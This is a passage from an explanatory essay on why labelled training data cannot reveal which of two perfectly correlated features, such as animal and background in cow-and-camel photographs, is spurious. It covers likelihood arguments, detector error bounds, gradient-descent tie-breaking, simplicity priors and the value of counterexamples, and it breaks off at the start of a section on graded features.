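# Why training data alone cannot show which of two perfectly correlated features is spurious

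## The setting: two features that never come apart

In supervised learning, a program derives a rule for sorting inputs from examples that people have already sorted. Given enough chest X-rays labelled "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", for example, it derives a rule for labelling new ones. That rule may not be the one the designers intended. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a pneumonia detector that did well on scans from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The program had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. Pneumonia is more common in some hospitals than in others, so the program could predict fairly well from the hospital alone whether a patient had it.

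Researchers call the link between the token and the disease a spurious correlation because it holds in the examples but nobody should rely on it. Such a link usually has exceptions. A hospital with many pneumonia cases also scans people with healthy lungs, and those scans are evidence against the shortcut. The problem is worse when two properties of the inputs go together in every example and the designer cares about only one of them. Can anything in the examples then show which one?

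### Cows on grass, camels on sand

The standard example began with a real failure. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger. It returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99 for a cow on an Alpine pasture. For one beach scene with a cow in it, the top five tags included "water" and "seashore" but no animal, and for another the closest tag was "mammal". Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turned this into a thought experiment in which most cows are in green pastures and most camels are in deserts. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, used the version that is relevant here, in which every cow is in a pasture and every camel is in a desert.

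Suppose a designer has 1,000 photographs, half showing a cow and half showing a camel. Every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. The designer labels the cow photographs 1 and the camel photographs 0.

| | Grass | Sand |
|---|---|---|
| **Cow** (label 1) | 500 | 0 |
| **Camel** (label 0) | 0 | 500 |

The 1 or 0 is the *label*. The *training data* consist only of the 1,000 pairs of photograph and label, with no instructions, class names, photo locations, or additional unlabeled photographs. Leaving out the class names matters because anyone who knows English could use the word "cow" to identify which part of a picture the label refers to, which they couldn't do with only a 1.

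A *feature* is a property that can be read off an input, such as the shape of the animal in a photograph or the background behind it. Let $a(x) = 1$ if photograph $x$ shows a cow and 0 if it shows a camel, and let $b(x) = 1$ if the ground is grass and 0 if it is sand. In the table above, $a(x) = b(x)$ for every photograph, and both equal the label. This is *complete correlation*, in which two features agree on every training example and so predict the label equally well. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) expresses the condition through the Pearson correlation coefficient, a standard measure of how closely two quantities vary together. The coefficient between the features is exactly 1 where the labelled examples come from, and less than 1 among the inputs the model receives later.

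The *intended feature* is the one the designer wants the label to track, here the animal. It depends on the designer and could easily have been different. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) point out in *Predicting is not Understanding* that prioritising colour or texture over shape is a mistake with birds and cars, but would be sensible for traffic signs or for marking out regions in medical images. A *spurious feature* is one that predicts the label in training but should not be relied on. Writers give different reasons for why it should not be, but according to *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024), they often call a feature spurious when a model uses it but the developers do not think it relevant.

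The table's cells for cows on sand and camels on grass are empty. An unlabeled photograph that belongs in either cell is a *conflict input*, because the rules "1 if cow" and "1 if grass" give opposite answers on it. If the same photograph is added to the training data with a label, it becomes a *counterexample*, also called a minority example. Unlike a conflict input, a counterexample shows which rule agrees with the label for that photograph.

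With counterexamples in the data, the table might look like this:

| | Grass | Sand |
|---|---|---|
| **Cow** (label 1) | 475 | 25 |
| **Camel** (label 0) | 25 | 475 |

This is *incomplete correlation*. Animal and background agree on 950 photographs and disagree on 50. (The Pearson coefficient is 0.9, not 0.95, because in a balanced table like this one it equals the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements.) The animal rule still gets all 1,000 labels right, while the background rule gets 50 wrong.

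A 5% share of mismatched examples is fairly typical of the literature. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports training groups of 3,498, 184, 56 and 1,057 images for Waterbirds, a widely used benchmark made by pasting pictures of birds onto scenes of land or water. Bird and background do not match in the two smallest groups, which together contain 240 of the 4,795 images, almost exactly 5%. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) sets the agreement between animal and background at 95%, 97% and 99% in the three standard data sources of its artificial cow-and-camel task.

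Daniels and colleagues observe that most research on spurious correlation has studied this incomplete case. The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) includes it in the formal definition, in which the spurious attribute occurs in more than one class. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) uses a benchmark that pairs types of dog with backgrounds at 90% and 10%. When Lee and colleagues made a complete version of Waterbirds by removing the two small groups, they knew of no earlier method designed for such data.

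### Why the usual test does not help

A classifier is a rule that takes an input and returns a label. Teney and colleagues set out the standard way of producing one. The designer shuffles the labelled examples and splits them at random, keeping one part for training and holding the other back. The designer then picks a family of candidate rules, nowadays usually a neural network, which is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers in it. An optimisation procedure changes those numbers step by step so as to reduce the average error on the training part,

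$$R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big),$$

where $f$ is the rule, $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the $i$-th photograph and its label, $n$ is the number of training examples, and $\ell$ is the penalty for the rule's answer on one of them. Finally the designer measures the rule on the part held back, and perhaps goes round again with a different network or different settings.

If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, $R$ is the share of mistakes. (Penalties used in practice are also above 0 for correct answers given with low confidence.) On all 1,000 photographs in the first table, the animal rule and the background rule both score 0. In the second table, the animal rule scores 0 and the background rule scores 0.05, which gives a procedure that minimizes error at least some basis for favoring the animal rule.

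Testing on held-out photographs cannot separate the two rules either. It can expose memorisation, because a rule that had stored its training photographs one by one would fail on new ones. But suppose the designer holds back 200 of the 1,000 photographs. Each of the 200 shows a cow on grass or a camel on sand, because the collection contains nothing else. The test set therefore has the same two empty cells as the training set, and both rules score 200 out of 200. Lee and colleagues make the general point that a model's predictions on data from the training source, held out or not, cannot distinguish between rules that all do nearly perfectly on that source.

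New photographs from the same source do not help if the source never produces a cow on sand. Even if one photograph in 10,000 breaks the correlation, a new batch of 1,000 will contain no such photograph about nine times in ten.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell stars from moons in images where the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but no better than guessing when the shapes appeared in other places. It had used location to classify the images. A test set drawn from the same source as the training set could not have revealed this, because it would have had the same layout.

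The effect is messier in real data but still easy to see. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on wildlife photographs taken by automatic cameras on even-numbered days. They tested it on pictures from odd-numbered days at the same cameras and on pictures from cameras in new places. Among pictures with an animal in them, it got 19.06% wrong at the familiar cameras and 41.04% wrong at the new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%. The rate at the new cameras was still more than twice the rate at the familiar ones, so the wider scenery cannot be the whole explanation. The correlation in this study is not complete either, but the results show that testing in familiar places can make a classifier look much more accurate than it is in new ones.

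How often the wrong rule fails depends on the *mix rate*, $r$, the share of new inputs on which the two features disagree. If the designer wants the model to classify by animal but it has learned to classify by background, its accuracy on new cow and camel photographs is $1 - r$. At a mix rate of 0.1 it is right nine times in ten, and at a mix rate of 1, with every cow on sand and every camel on grass, it is always wrong. In a test set split off from the first table, $r$ is 0, so its accuracy there is 100%.

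This problem is called *underspecification*, meaning that several rules fit the training data equally well but differ on other inputs. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) distinguish it from failures in which the unwanted feature improves the score. For example, a skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The surgeon may have known things that the picture does not show, so a rule that ignored the ink would have done worse on data from the training source. In the cow example, the animal rule and the background rule both make no mistakes on the training data, so using the background does not improve the score.

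### The claim, and what it leaves alone

If two features agree on every training example, the rules "the label follows the first feature" and "the label follows the second feature" fit the training data equally well, so the data cannot show which feature is spurious. Calling either one spurious relies on a premise from outside the data.

The proof is short and rests on the fact that a designer who cared only about terrain could have written down the same 1,000 digits. Geirhos and colleagues had already made this point about their stars and moons, writing that the difference between the intended solution and the shortcut is "not something a neural network can possibly infer from the training data". Sometimes the premise from outside the data is explicit. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), which presents a method for training classifiers to ignore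 backgrounds, starts by assuming that the foreground of an image causally determines the label and the background does not. That is a good assumption for cows and camels, but counting the photographs in the first table could not establish it.

Two features can always occur together without resembling each other. Anyone can tell a cow from a field in a single photograph. Geirhos and colleagues repeat a story, from a personal communication and so perhaps to be taken lightly, about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in the colour of its walls. The rats were actually going by the smell of the paint. Colour and smell are very different, but the experiment confounded them because each colour of paint had its own odour.

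A trained model may still learn the right feature. Both features fit the data equally well, so which one it learns depends on the learner's *inductive bias*, meaning whatever other than the data leads it to one fitting rule rather than another. This bias can favour either feature. The network that sorted stars and moons by location was fully connected, with a separate adjustable weight for every pixel position. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the design of a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors all over the image, would have ruled out that shortcut. Much smaller differences can matter too. D'Amour and colleagues found that networks that differed in training only by the random seed, the number that sets chance choices such as the starting weights, could score alike on held-out data but behave differently under tests designed to probe them. So a model trained on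 the first table may well learn to recognise cows, even though the labels fit the wrong rule equally well.

People can notice the ambiguity by sorting the photographs by background, which reveals the two empty cells, but with real data the hard part is thinking of the background. Some methods search for rival rules automatically. Teney and colleagues train several models on the same examples while pushing them to rely on different features, and take success as a sign that the task is underspecified. Lee and colleagues train one network with several outputs that must all fit the labelled examples but give statistically independent predictions on a separate set of unlabelled images. On the cow and camel photographs, one output might follow the animal and another the background. Someone who looked at both would know that the examples fit two rules, but would still need more information to tell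 which one the designer meant. To get it, Lee and colleagues propose asking for the label of a single cow in the desert.

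## The argument from identical data

Two designers could have produced the same 1,000 labelled photographs of cows and camels. In world A, the designer cares about animals and writes 1 for a cow. In world B, the designer is mapping grazing land and writes 1 for grass. Both take their photographs in the same places, where cows stand only on grass and camels only on sand. The spurious feature is therefore the background in world A and the animal in world B. Suppose someone receives only the photographs and labels and wants to know which world they came from.

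### Why the evidence cancels

The usual way to compare two hypotheses is to work out how probable the data are under each, which statisticians call the *likelihood*. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the source produces photograph $x$, and suppose that it produces each photograph independently of the others. In world A, the probability of the whole dataset $D$ is

$$P(D \mid A) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}[y_i = a(x_i)],$$

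where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. For world B, replace $a(x_i)$ with $b(x_i)$. The two features agree on every photograph that the source can produce, so the replacement changes nothing, and the ratio of the two likelihoods is 1. Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change the odds between two hypotheses, then gives

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)} \cdot \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

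Suppose someone thinks, before opening the file, that the odds are 19 to 1 in favour of a designer who cares about animals. After studying all 1,000 photographs, they should still give the same odds. Their confidence may well be justified, but it comes from knowing what people usually label, not from the photographs.

More photographs of cows and camels from the same source would not help, because each one multiplies the odds by 1. Even a million would leave them at 19 to 1. A larger dataset does help in many other problems, where small differences between the hypotheses add up. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 51% of the time. If 51% of 10,000 tosses land heads, that result is about 7 times as probable with the biased coin as with the fair one. If the share is the same over 100,000 tosses, the ratio is nearly 500 million.

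Random labelling mistakes also leave the two likelihoods equal. If both designers mislabel 2% of the photographs at random, each photograph contributes a factor of 0.98 or 0.02 to the likelihood, and that factor is the same in both worlds.

A better objection concerns $p(x)$, which the proof assumes is the same in both worlds. A designer mapping terrain would probably have photographed some empty fields, so an animal in every one of the 1,000 pictures is evidence for world A to anyone who knows how people map terrain. But that knowledge is about designers, and it is not in the file. Someone who believed that surveyors always include an animal for scale would see the same pictures and keep their odds at 19 to 1.

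### What a detector could achieve

The same reasoning limits any automatic method for finding spurious features. A *detector* is any procedure that takes a labelled dataset and outputs either "the background is spurious" or "the animal is spurious". It can be arbitrarily complex and can use random numbers. Let $q$ be the probability that it outputs "the background is spurious", taken over both the random draw of photographs and the detector's own randomness. Any given dataset is equally likely in both worlds, so $q$ is the same in both.

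In world A the background really is spurious, and the detector errs with probability $1-q$. In world B it errs with probability $q$. Its error rate in the worse of the two worlds is therefore

$$\max(1-q,\; q) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A coin toss is right half the time in either world, so no detector has a better worst case. A detector that is right 99% of the time in world A is wrong 99% of the time in world B. Detectors could still be useful in practice. If 95% of designers care about animals, a detector that always calls the background spurious will be right 95% of the time, but it could do that without the data. Letting a detector decline to answer would avoid some errors, but it would decline equally often in both worlds.

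The field covers more of the picture than the cow, its colour varies less, and a network may learn to recognise it sooner. A detector could measure these differences and reliably tell the two features apart, but the measurements are the same whether the designer wants to classify animals or terrain. The bound therefore already covers a detector that uses them. Inferring that a feature is spurious because it is easier to learn requires the further premise that spurious features tend to be the easier ones.

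Many methods rely on a premise of this kind. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) criticises the "tenuous assumptions" behind them, such as that networks learn spurious features faster or represent them more simply. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) tests what happens when such an assumption is false. It starts from a standard benchmark of handwritten digits in red or green. The digit's shape matches the label 75% of the time in both the training and test data. Its colour matches the label 80% of the time in one half of the training data and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test data. A model that relies on colour therefore performs poorly on the test data.

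A second version reverses the roles of shape and colour. Colour matches the label 85% of the time in both halves of the training data and in the test data, while shape matches it 80% of the time in one half, 70% in the other and 10% in the test data. When the two halves are pooled, each combination of shape, colour and label has the same frequency in both versions. They are therefore two worlds with the same pooled training data, although shape and colour are only partly correlated and neither predicts the label perfectly.

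| Training method | Shape is the reliable feature: training / test accuracy | Colour is the reliable feature: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 86.4% / 14.5% | 86.3% / 80.1% |
| Learning from failures | 76.7% / 21.2% | 76.6% / 74.2% |
| Environment inference | 72.5% / 67.2% | 74.0% / 17.8% |

The second and third methods begin by training an ordinary model, on the assumption that it will rely on the spurious feature, and then try to correct for its errors. Each has similar training accuracy in both versions but does badly on the test data in one of them. Anyone who tried only the first version would think environment inference had succeeded. Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, did well in both, with 66.4% and 84.7%. But it also received a record of which half of the training data each image came from, and that record would not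 have helped if the features had agreed on every image in both halves.

Lin and colleagues also prove a general result. They want a model to use the features that directly cause the label, but they show that these features are not *identifiable* from inputs and labels alone, meaning that even unlimited data would not reveal them. This is because some other process, with different causes, always generates the same distribution of inputs and labels.

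The argument also implies that no trained model can have more than 50% accuracy in both worlds on conflict inputs, such as photographs of cows on sand. The right answer to such an input in world A is wrong in world B, so a model that is right on 80% of them in world A is right on 20% of them in world B.

Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022), in *Nuisances via Negativa*, prove a related theorem for features that predict the label imperfectly. The label is a fair coin toss. One feature matches it 90% of the time everywhere, and the other matches it 90% of the time in training but at a different rate elsewhere. In one family of worlds the reliable feature is the first number in the input, and in the other family it is the second. The training data are the same in both families. Two binary features allow only 16 rules, so Puli and colleagues check them all. Copying the first number is the only rule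 that beats chance throughout the first family, and it is always wrong in one of the worlds in the second family. Any rule that an algorithm learns from the shared training data therefore does no better than chance in at least one world.

Both papers conclude that learning to ignore spurious features takes knowledge beyond the labelled examples. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, similarly argues that nearly every feature of a text correlates with the label to some extent, so it takes domain knowledge to say which correlations are dangerous.

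### All the rules that fit

Animal and background are not the only two candidates. A rule that looks at just these two features has to give an answer for four kinds of photograph. The training data settle two of the answers and leave the other two open, so four rules fit:

| Rule | Cow on grass | Camel on sand | Cow on sand | Camel on grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if cow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 if grass | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
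| 1 if both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 if either | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves a general version of this result by counting. If there are $N$ possible inputs and $k$ possible labels, and the data cover $m$ of the inputs, then $k^{N-m}$ rules fit the data. At any input the data do not cover, these rules split evenly among the labels. Here $2^{4-2}=4$ rules fit, and for a cow on sand, two output 1 and two output 0.

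Real networks can represent far more rules than this, and most of them make at least a few mistakes. Lee and colleagues therefore define a set of rules that are good enough. For a family of rules $\mathcal{F}$ and a source of data $p$, the *ε-optimal set* is

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} \mid \mathcal{L}_p(f) \le \varepsilon \},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_p(f)$ is the average penalty that rule $f$ incurs on data from the source. All four rules in the table belong to the set even when $\varepsilon$ is 0. If the penalty simply counts mistakes and there are two possible labels, any two rules in the set disagree on at most a share $2\varepsilon$ of the source's photographs, because wherever they disagree one of them is wrong.

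Cross-validation holds back each fifth of the data in turn and averages the five scores. It is no better than a single held-out test at showing which feature is spurious, because the two features are perfectly correlated in every fifth. On the cow and camel photographs, a rule based on the animal and a rule based on the background both score 100% all five times.

Lee and colleagues say that the training source gives "insufficient reason" to prefer any member of the set, and they recommend spreading belief over many of them. This advice is reasonable for someone who knows nothing else about the task, but it goes further than the proof. The proof leaves prior odds unchanged, whether they were 1 to 1 or 19 to 1. Someone with good grounds for thinking the designer wants animals does not have to become less sure because the data also fit another rule.

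The ε-optimal set is usually too big to handle, so Lee and colleagues also define a smaller version, which treats two rules as the same if they give the same answers on a chosen collection of unlabelled inputs. If the collection has only cows on grass and camels on sand, all four rules in the table count as one. Adding a cow on sand splits them into two pairs, and then adding a camel on grass separates all four. Unlabelled photographs can therefore show that the choice of rule matters, but not which rule is right.

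A designer has to use one rule, so D'Amour and colleagues apply the term *underspecification* to the *pipeline*, the whole procedure for training and validating a model. An underspecified pipeline can return different models with the same held-out scores. If the scores do not determine which model it returns, some other detail of the procedure does, though people often treat the models as interchangeable because their scores are the same.

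### How a change of units can decide

Even a linear model with two weights shows how minor that detail can be. D'Amour and colleagues compare underspecification to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations, and this model is an example of such a system.

Code each feature as $+1$ or $-1$. A cow on grass is then the input $(1, 1)$ with label $1$, and a camel on sand is $(-1,-1)$ with label $-1$. The model computes

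$$f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2,$$

where $x_1$ is the animal and $x_2$ the background, and it answers "1" if the result is positive and "−1" if it is negative. It reproduces every label exactly when $w_1 + w_2 = 1$. That is one equation with two unknowns. The weights $(1, 0)$ satisfy it and give the animal rule. The weights $(0, 1)$ satisfy it too and give the background rule, and so do stranger choices such as $(3, -2)$. On a cow on sand, which is the input $(1,-1)$, these three models output $1$, $-1$ and $5$.

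The standard training method is gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. In this example both weights start at 0. The two features are equal on every training example, so each step changes both weights by the same amount, and they stop at $(0.5, 0.5)$. Of all the pairs that fit, this one has the smallest norm, meaning the smallest $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment* (2020) notes that gradient descent on squared error is well known to reach the minimum-norm solution in linear models, given a suitable starting point. For a cow on sand, the output is $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$, which favors neither label.

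Now suppose that someone records the background on a scale that makes its numbers three times larger, as when a length in yards becomes a length in feet. A cow on grass is now $(1, 3)$ and a camel on sand is $(-1, -3)$. The photographs are the same and so are the labels. The weights fit if $w_1 + 3w_2 = 1$, and the minimum-norm solution is $(0.1, 0.3)$. It fits the training data perfectly, since $0.1 + 0.3 \times 3 = 1$. A cow on sand is now $(1, -3)$, and the model's output is

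$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-3) = -0.8.$$

The model follows the background. If the animal's numbers had been three times larger instead, the output would have been $+0.8$ and the model would have followed the animal. In general, multiplying the background's numbers by $c$ gives an output of $(1-c^2)/(1+c^2)$ for a cow on sand, which is negative whenever $c$ is greater than 1. The choice of units determined which feature the model used, although the units have nothing to do with what the designer wanted.

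Scale can lead a model to rely on the wrong feature even when some training examples contradict that feature. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model on 1,000 examples in which one feature always matched the label and a shortcut matched it about 90% of the time. They multiplied the shortcut by 10 and added 298 columns of random noise. The model got every training example right, but it got less than 40% right on new data in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. It had relied mostly on the shortcut and used the noise to fit the training examples that the shortcut got wrong.

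As a remedy, Puli and colleagues propose training the model so that its output favours the correct label by the same margin on every example. This works in their task because a model that relies on the shortcut has smaller margins where the shortcut is wrong. When the two features are perfectly correlated, the shortcut is never wrong, and every pair of weights that adds up to 1 already gives equal margins.

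Putting all features on the same scale before training keeps the choice of units from affecting the result. *Normalized Online Learning* (2014) describes a version of gradient descent that does this automatically by tracking the largest value of each feature so far and adjusting its steps accordingly. But putting the cow and camel features on the same scale also brings back the weights $(0.5, 0.5)$ and the output of 0, which favors neither class.

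Real images do not come with one number for the animal and one for the background. Suppose one pixel shows the animal and three show the background, all on the same scale. A cow on grass is then $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, and the minimum-norm solution gives each pixel a weight of 0.25. For a cow on sand, the output is $0.25 - 0.75 = -0.5$. The background determines the sign because it takes up more of the picture. A designer could correct for that too, but only by knowing which pixels show the background.

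### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

Perhaps a general principle could choose between the rules without any knowledge of the designer. The natural candidate is Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest explanation that fits. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) carefully defend it for cases in which new data differ from the training data. They count a rule as simple if it is *sparse*, meaning that it depends on few features. In their example, a network learns to distinguish cats from dogs using images whose top-left pixel is always red. The images fit the rule "cat or dog", but also a rule that gives the right answer when the pixel is red and the opposite answer when it is yellow. Sparsity favours the first rule because it depends on only one feature.

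In the cows and camels example, preferring sparse rules helps by eliminating "1 if both" and "1 if either", which depend on two features. But the animal rule and the background rule each depend on one feature, so sparsity gives no reason to prefer either.

Aaronson and colleagues also prove that, with enough training examples, any sparse rule that fits them will probably do well on new data. This guarantee requires the new data to resemble the training data in the features that the true rule and the learned rule use. If the true rule uses the animal and the learned rule uses the background, animals and backgrounds must go together in the new data as they did in training. A cow on sand violates this condition, so the guarantee does not cover the photographs on which the two rules differ.

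Sparsity also depends on the list of features. Suppose we describe each photograph by two facts: which animal it shows, and whether the animal is on its usual background. The animal rule still needs only the first fact, but the background rule now needs both, because we can tell that the ground is sand only if we know that the animal is a cow and that it is not in its usual place. Sparsity therefore favours the animal rule. If the two facts are instead what the ground is and whether the animal is on its usual background, sparsity favours the background rule. Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge that their razor depends on how one describes the inputs, and they start by assuming that we observe the world through certain distinguished features.

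Under other measures of simplicity, one rule is simpler than the other, but it is not always the one the designer wants. A program can probably separate green ground from yellow ground by averaging the colours in the picture, whereas recognising a cow in any pose takes much more computation. Applying Occam's razor with ease of computation as the measure of simplicity would therefore mean choosing the background rule.

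A preference for simplicity is itself a prior and needs its own defence. Ebtekar and colleagues give an example in arithmetic modulo 19, where numbers wrap around after 18 as hours do on a clock. A function takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Almost everyone would guess that it takes 0 to 0, because it seems to be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. But $x^3 - 4x^2 - 6x + 9$ also fits all three observations, and it takes 0 to 9. How simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it, even if the identity function seems obviously simpler here. As Ebtekar and colleagues point out, one can design a language in which the shortest descriptions belong to whatever one already thought most probable, so any prior can be presented as a preference for simplicity.

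In most image-labelling tasks so far, designers have wanted the object and not the scenery, which is a good reason to guess that the label refers to the cow. But this reason comes from outside the 1,000 photographs. Ebtekar and colleagues add that experience cannot be the ultimate justification, because learning from past tasks is itself a learning problem. If each past task is one observation, the same counting argument applies, and the possible continuations split evenly over what the next task might be. Past tasks are a guide to the next one only if we assume that tasks resemble each other.

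Ebtekar and colleagues defend simplicity as a preference for rules that are short to state given everything the learner already knows. They prove that another method can beat this one only to the extent that its code contains extra information about the data. This may be the best available answer to the general problem. Someone who knows what people usually label could use it to favour the animal rule, because "what people usually label" would then be a short description of that rule. But the preference for the animal rule would come from that prior knowledge, and Ebtekar and colleagues themselves describe the bias as external to the data.

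Every prediction about an unseen input needs some assumption that the data do not supply, but complete correlation requires assuming more. Suppose that the label always follows either the animal or the background, and that nobody knows which. This assumption treats the two features alike, and it is enough to identify the right one if the training data include even one correctly labelled cow on sand. Under complete correlation there is no such photograph, so both rules fit the data however many photographs there are, and only an assumption that treats the two features differently can choose between them.

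## What counterexamples add, and what they leave open

Adding more photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand to the file does not change the odds between the two designers. A labeled photograph of a cow on sand does, because the designer in world A, who cares about animals, should label it 1, while the designer in world B, who is mapping grazing land, should label it 0.

### How far one photograph moves the odds

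Suppose each designer mislabels a share $\varepsilon$ of the photographs at random. (This $\varepsilon$ is an error rate, not the threshold in the ε-optimal set.) A cow on sand then has the label 1 with probability $1-\varepsilon$ in world A and $\varepsilon$ in world B. By Bayes' rule, a label of 1 in the file multiplies the odds in favour of world A by $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$, which is 99 at an error rate of 1% and 9 at 10%.

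Independent counterexamples multiply, so at an error rate of 10%, three that all fit the animal rule give a factor of $9 \times 9 \times 9 = 729$. Counterexamples that point in opposite directions cancel one for one. If the labels of $s$ counterexamples fit the animal and the labels of $t$ fit the background, then

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)^{s-t} \cdot \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

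Prior odds still matter when counterexamples are few. With a 10% error rate, someone who began at 19 to 1 in favour of world A would still favour it at about 2 to 1 after finding one cow on sand labelled 0. A second such photograph would bring them to about 4 to 1 in favour of world B.

The matching photographs contribute nothing to this. In the earlier table with 950 matching photographs and 50 mismatched ones, someone could delete the 950 and reach the same odds. The 50 are more than enough. If all their labels fit the animal, the factor at an error rate of 10% is $9^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$. (A network trained by gradient descent may make far less of the same 50 photographs than Bayes' rule does.)

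It also matters which combination of animal and background the counterexamples show. Four rules fit the original data: "1 if cow", "1 if grass", "1 if both" and "1 if either". With accurate labels, a cow on sand labelled 1 eliminates "1 if grass" and "1 if both". It leaves "1 if cow" and "1 if either", which only a camel on grass can separate. Without one, the features "cow" and "cow or grass" stay perfectly correlated, however many cows on sand a designer collects.

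### What the calculation assumes about labels

The odds calculation assumes that labels still match the designer's intention where the two features conflict. A low error rate over the whole dataset does not guarantee this. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 labels (1%) are wrong, but all 10 are among the 50 mismatched photographs. The error rate there is 20%, so each counterexample multiplies the odds by 4 instead of 99. Mistakes could well cluster like this, because an annotator in a hurry may glance at a green field and write 1. If annotators mislabeled half the mismatched photographs, counterexamples would not change the odds, and if they mislabeled more than half, counterexamples would favor the wrong feature.

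We cannot work out this error rate from the photographs and labels, because counting the mistakes on cows on sand requires knowing the right label for a cow on sand. If all 50 labels fit the animal, the designer may care about animals and employ careful annotators, or may care about terrain and employ annotators who get every mismatched photograph wrong. The second explanation is far-fetched, but only because of what we know about how annotators behave. So even a counterexample settles the matter only when combined with an assumption from outside the data, though a much weaker one than we needed without counterexamples. The assumption that annotators are usually right about difficult photographs treats animal and background alike, and most people would accept it without knowing the task.

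The features can also be recorded wrongly. Suppose that one photograph in 1,000 shows a cow on sand, and one in 100 shows a cow on dry, pale grass that a background-sorting program reports as sand. Ten of every eleven apparent counterexamples are then ordinary cows on grass, which have the label 1 in both worlds. Even with perfect labels, an apparent cow on sand is labelled 1 with probability 1 in world A and 10/11 in world B, so seeing that label multiplies the odds by only 1.1. When real counterexamples are this rare, it is worth having a person check each apparent one.

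### Samples without counterexamples

A source may produce counterexamples even if the two cells for them are empty in a table of 1,000 photographs. If a share $p$ of the source's photographs break the correlation, a sample of $n$ contains no counterexample with probability $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.001$ and $n = 1{,}000$, this probability is 37%.

The same formula gives an upper bound on the rate. Setting $(1-p)^n$ equal to 0.05 gives $p \approx 3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly $-3$. Any higher rate would have produced at least one counterexample more than 95% of the time. After 1,000 photographs without one, a designer can be fairly confident that the source breaks the correlation in fewer than about 3 of every 1,000 photographs. The bound applies only to that source, and the mix rate among the photographs that the finished model will receive could still be anything.

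The calculation also shows how much data to collect. If one photograph in 1,000 is a counterexample, it takes about 3,000 photographs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, and about 6,300 to have the same chance of finding at least three.

In small samples, two features can match perfectly by accident. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, consider a dataset with $n$ examples of a rare class, the positives, and a larger number of negatives. In each example, an irrelevant feature is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. The probability that it has the same value in all $n$ positives is $2^{1-n}$, because the first positive fixes the value and each of the other $n-1$ matches it with probability one half. This probability is 1 when there is one positive and 1/512 when there are ten.

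Images have so many properties that even one-in-512 coincidences are likely. Among a million independent irrelevant features, about two would have the same value in all of 20 positives. Negatives can expose these coincidences, because about half of them should share the value too. Hackstein and Bender point out that this fails for features that rarely occur among negatives, such as a copyright tag. They also find that too many negatives can reduce accuracy. They trained a classifier on medical images in which 90% of the 100 positives, but only 10% of the negatives, came from one hospital. Accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and hospital was lowest with equal numbers of positives and negatives, rose with a moderate surplus of negatives, and fell again at 30 negatives for each positive.

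Chance cannot explain the perfect correlation in the 1,000 photos of cows and camels. A feature set by coin flips would match all 1,000 labels, or be the opposite of all of them, with probability $2^{-999}$. Something must connect grass with cows, whether farming, biology or the photographers' choice of places to visit. But this does not help to choose between the features, because a designer in world B would explain the link between cows and the label "grass" in the same way. More data from the same source would soon break an accidental match, but no amount of it would break a match with a lasting cause.

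### Features that come in degrees

A dataset can look complete only because the table is coarse. Some animals stand half hidden in fog, and some fields are patchy.

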